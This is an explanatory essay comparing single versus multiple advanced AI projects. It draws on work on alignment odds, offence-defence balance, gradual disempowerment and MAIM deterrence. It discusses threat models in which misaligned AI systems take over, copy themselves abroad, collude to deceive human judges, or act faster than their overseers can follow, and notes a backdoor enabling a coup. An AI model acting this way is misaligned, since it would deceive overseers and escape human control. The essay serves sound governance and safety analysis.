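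Systems can also combine into one by agreement, for example by building a joint successor. The number of systems would then matter most when they made the deal. An aligned system that took part could get people a share, but one that arrived a month later might have nothing left to bargain over.

### The 10% thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people are safer with several systems than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good future. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for people. Some misaligned systems might also seek people as partners, since small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

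If only three developers build such systems, and each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 73% chance that none is. One reader of the draft doubted that the chances would be independent. He expected nearly every attempt at alignment to fail until researchers understand enough, and nearly every attempt to work after that. It would then be unlikely for exactly one system out of ten to be aligned.

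The last column of the table shows how this affects the argument. It assumes a 10% chance that researchers understand enough, in which case each system has a 91% chance of being aligned; otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Overall, any single system still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Number of systems | At least one aligned, if independent | At least one aligned, if nearly all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
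| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |

The benefit of having several systems also has to outweigh the danger of a war between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in such a war, and that someone who expects constant conflict might reasonably prefer to gamble on a single system. Suppose people value a future in which every system is aligned at 100, one with both aligned and misaligned systems at 80, and one with no aligned system at 0. A single system is worth 10. Three systems are worth about 22 if they are independent, and about 12 if they are almost always all aligned or all misaligned. If a war would destroy everything, three independent systems are better than one unless the chance of war is above 54%. If the three are almost always alike, a 14% chance of war is enough to make the single system better.

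The value of 80 is generous, because one aligned system may not secure much for people. In the simplest model of conflict, it has a 33% chance of defeating two misaligned rivals that each match its strength and fight together. If small advantages count for more, that chance could be 11%. It would be lower still if safety work had delayed the aligned system or made it slightly less capable. The two rivals might also make a deal that excludes both the aligned system and the people it represents.

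### Whether attack or defence is easier

The thought experiment assumes that one good system can help people more than a bad one can harm them. In debates about whether to combine AI projects, some people take the opposite view. They compare each new project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some deadly ones, so more projects mean more chances of disaster. Others reply that one responsible developer could rescue the situation, for example by finding a reliable alignment method and sharing it.

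The table shows the chance of a good outcome under each view, assuming the systems are independent.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Three systems, if one aligned system can protect people | Three systems, if one misaligned system can ruin everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

Which of the last two columns is closer to the truth depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. Millidge compares misaligned AI systems to criminals, who make up a noticeable part of every society without destroying it. The police and the law-abiding majority can contain them because one criminal can do only limited damage. If one AI system could release a pathogen that killed most people before anyone developed a vaccine, a majority of aligned systems would not be enough to protect people.

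The balance may also differ between kinds of attack. Heavy investment in finding and fixing software flaws might make computers much harder to break into while doing nothing to stop a pathogen. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so one weak area may be enough.

AI systems can also be much better at defending themselves than at defending people. A system can keep offline copies of itself in several countries, and pathogens don't affect it. Rival systems could therefore be safe from one another while people remained exposed to all of them. The defence in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model protects one AI system from another, so it can keep an outcome multipolar without making people safe.

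If attacking is easy, several powers probably won't coexist for long. Each has a reason to strike before the others do, and the winner may be the only one left. Millidge notes that stronger computer security makes it harder for a misaligned system to take over, but also makes it harder for an aligned system to disable misaligned rivals.

### The case for one careful project

If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, it seems better to have a single project that takes its time. It would have no close rival pushing it to cut corners and would build fewer dangerous systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay promoting the Foresight Institute's work on decentralised AI, lists the usual reasons to fear having several projects instead. Many groups could get AI-designed pathogens and cyberweapons, any powerful actor might attempt a takeover, and actors pursuing their own interests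 could all end up worse off. A single authority could in principle prevent all of this.

The essay's main concern is how that authority could go wrong. It might lock in its own values for everyone, or become stagnant and hard to reform. Competition for control of it would favour ruthless people, and one accident or break-in could affect the entire world. It would probably also spend less on looking for faults in its AI than many separate organisations would, so a deceptive system would have to fool fewer inspectors.

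One reader of the essay suggested two further advantages of having several systems. If two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, the judge can trust the debate more when the systems have unrelated designs, because they are less likely to be colluding. Even if people were too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems, human support might decide a conflict between them. This second advantage depends on the systems being closely matched, which is more likely when the developers are only weeks apart.

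A single project could also be dangerous if its AI does exactly what it is told. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others. Its proponents assume that the winner will keep control of its AI, but the winner may be a very small group. A backdoor inserted by one engineer could be enough for what the paper calls a snap coup, and whoever controlled the system would no longer have to answer to voters or courts.

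Suppose a single careful project has a 70% chance of aligning its system with its controllers' wishes, compared with 50% for a hurried one. If there is more than about a 29% chance that the controllers will then seize power, people's chance of a good outcome falls below the hurried project's 50%. This calculation treats a human dictatorship as being as bad as an AI takeover. Not everyone would accept that, since a dictator needs some living people to rule, though perhaps not many.

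*ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of concentrated power, concedes that a single project may still be the best available option, because separate projects may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

### How people could lose out without any plot

People could also lose control through competition, even if no AI system tried to seize power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes the production web, a slower scenario than the flash economy. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and they switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Their directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy.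 Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

Critch also tells versions with the same ending in which software replaces engineers before managers, or in which banks automate themselves to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. This is why he doubts that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would be enough.

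Critics answered that the companies' systems must be misaligned after all, because an AI that really served its company's shareholders would make sure they had food and air. One critic added that competition wouldn't force companies to abandon people, because looking after them would take so little of the companies' output. Suppose one company spends 1% of its output on people and reinvests the rest, while a rival reinvests everything and grows proportionally faster. By the time the rival has doubled in size ten times, it is only 7% larger than the first company. To become twice as large as the first company, it would have to double 100 times, which is far more than the Earth's resources would allow.

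Critch replied that the directors in his story have already told their systems to act faster than people can follow, because their rivals have done the same. The systems obey, but they make compromises the directors would have preferred to avoid. This suggests that competition threatens people's control more than their standard of living, at least at first. A company can easily afford to spend 1% on people, but it may not be able to wait a day for its directors' approval while its rivals sign contracts in seconds. Once people have lost control, they depend on the systems to keep spending the 1%.

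*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to states and culture. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because institutions need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and companies have to pay workers, who then spend the money. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do all this work, people may keep their votes and rights but lose most of their leverage. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens.

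One institution might correct another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. But those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. Countries that kept people in charge of their armies and ministries could also fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping this process.

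Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and conflict over who benefits. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing power to AI could likewise cause an upheaval long before AI systems can take power.

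Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed. Success would depend heavily on timing, because a general strike stops being a serious threat once AI systems have replaced the workers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective.

A single dominant power could stop companies and countries from competing in this way, which is an advantage, but that would remove only one of the causes. A world government that ran on AI labour would have as little need for its citizens as a national government that did so, and nobody could move abroad to escape it.

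### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to prevent any one country from dominating, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no country would try to race ahead alone.

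For this to work, several things have to be true. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probability of each for the case in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one person's judgements, but they show that the proposal can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

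The length of the lead affects several of these steps. If China expected to catch up within a few months, it might not think an attack was worth the risk. It would have more reason to attack if it expected American companies to automate their research and pull away. China might also doubt that superintelligence could overcome its nuclear weapons, since even a few surviving missiles could destroy American cities.

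Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a country that stops its AI project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow the country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. They add that rivals could reserve their strongest threats for especially dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors with no people involved.

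David Abecassis raised the separate problem that fully automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could let countries agree on earlier warning signs. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself, which their proposal would make more predictable. But a threat to bomb data centres is a new way for a war to start, and two countries can easily disagree about whether a project has crossed the threshold for an attack.

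Deterrence also works only while AI projects are easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if countries protected their projects well against hacking and sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours deterrence should want data centres in remote places but not the strongest possible computer security. Yet weak security also makes it easier for thieves to copy a model, or for a misaligned system to copy itself, which is how Agent-4 reached China in Veld's scenario. And a balance between the United States and China would not balance three American companies against one another.

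### Merging projects, keeping several or slowing them all

Merging the leading projects makes most sense if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe on its own and the merged project would be careful and accountable. A merger would remove competitive pressure from domestic rivals, and some people expect it to slow progress considerably. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merger would also remove independent companies that could test one another's systems, and might frighten rival countries into sabotage.

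How people govern a merged project may matter as much as whether projects merge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if the first project to build human-level AI might in effect become a world government. It favors a coalition of democratic countries over a company or a single state, with fixed voting shares and an expiry date. Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. The expiry date would work only if the coalition could enforce it against whoever controls the AI.

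Keeping several projects makes more sense if defence is easy, the systems' failures are fairly independent and concentrated human power is a serious danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest ways to make it more likely that several systems coexist. People could make a failed attack worse for the attacker, keep each system unsure whether it is ahead, and give defenders a head start with automated tools for fixing software flaws. Developers could also build systems whose goals need only limited resources, so that they would gain little more by conquering everything. However, one reader asked why a developer careless enough to build a misaligned system would adopt such safeguards. Some of these measures therefore need rules that apply to every developer, even though they are meant to keep developers separate.

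Simply adding more developers is less promising. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to shorten the lags between systems, but also to make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous ones and harder to find and disable them in time. Fear of a single winner can even give developers a reason to race because, as Millidge points out, a developer with no chance of coming first can still make it harder for the leader to dominate if it stays close behind.

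Slowing every project makes sense if extra time would make the systems much more likely to be aligned. This would help whether one system or several would be safer. In the example with independent systems, if each has a 10% chance of being aligned, going from one system to three raises the chance of a good outcome by 17 percentage points at best. Raising each system's chance to 50% adds 40 points with one system. With three, it adds 60 points if one aligned system can protect people, but only 12 if one misaligned system can ruin everything. In that last case, there would still be reason to have fewer projects even after slowing down.

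A slowdown that applies equally to everyone would also keep each developer's lag in time about the same while shrinking the gaps in capability. It is therefore compatible with keeping several projects, and it weakens the motive to race just to stop someone else from winning. But if some developers secretly continued, the slowdown would help the least trustworthy developers. Delaney therefore recommends research into how to verify an agreement, whether or not one favours deterrence. Reliable inspections would help countries enforce a slowdown and would make it harder for a merged project to hide what it was building.
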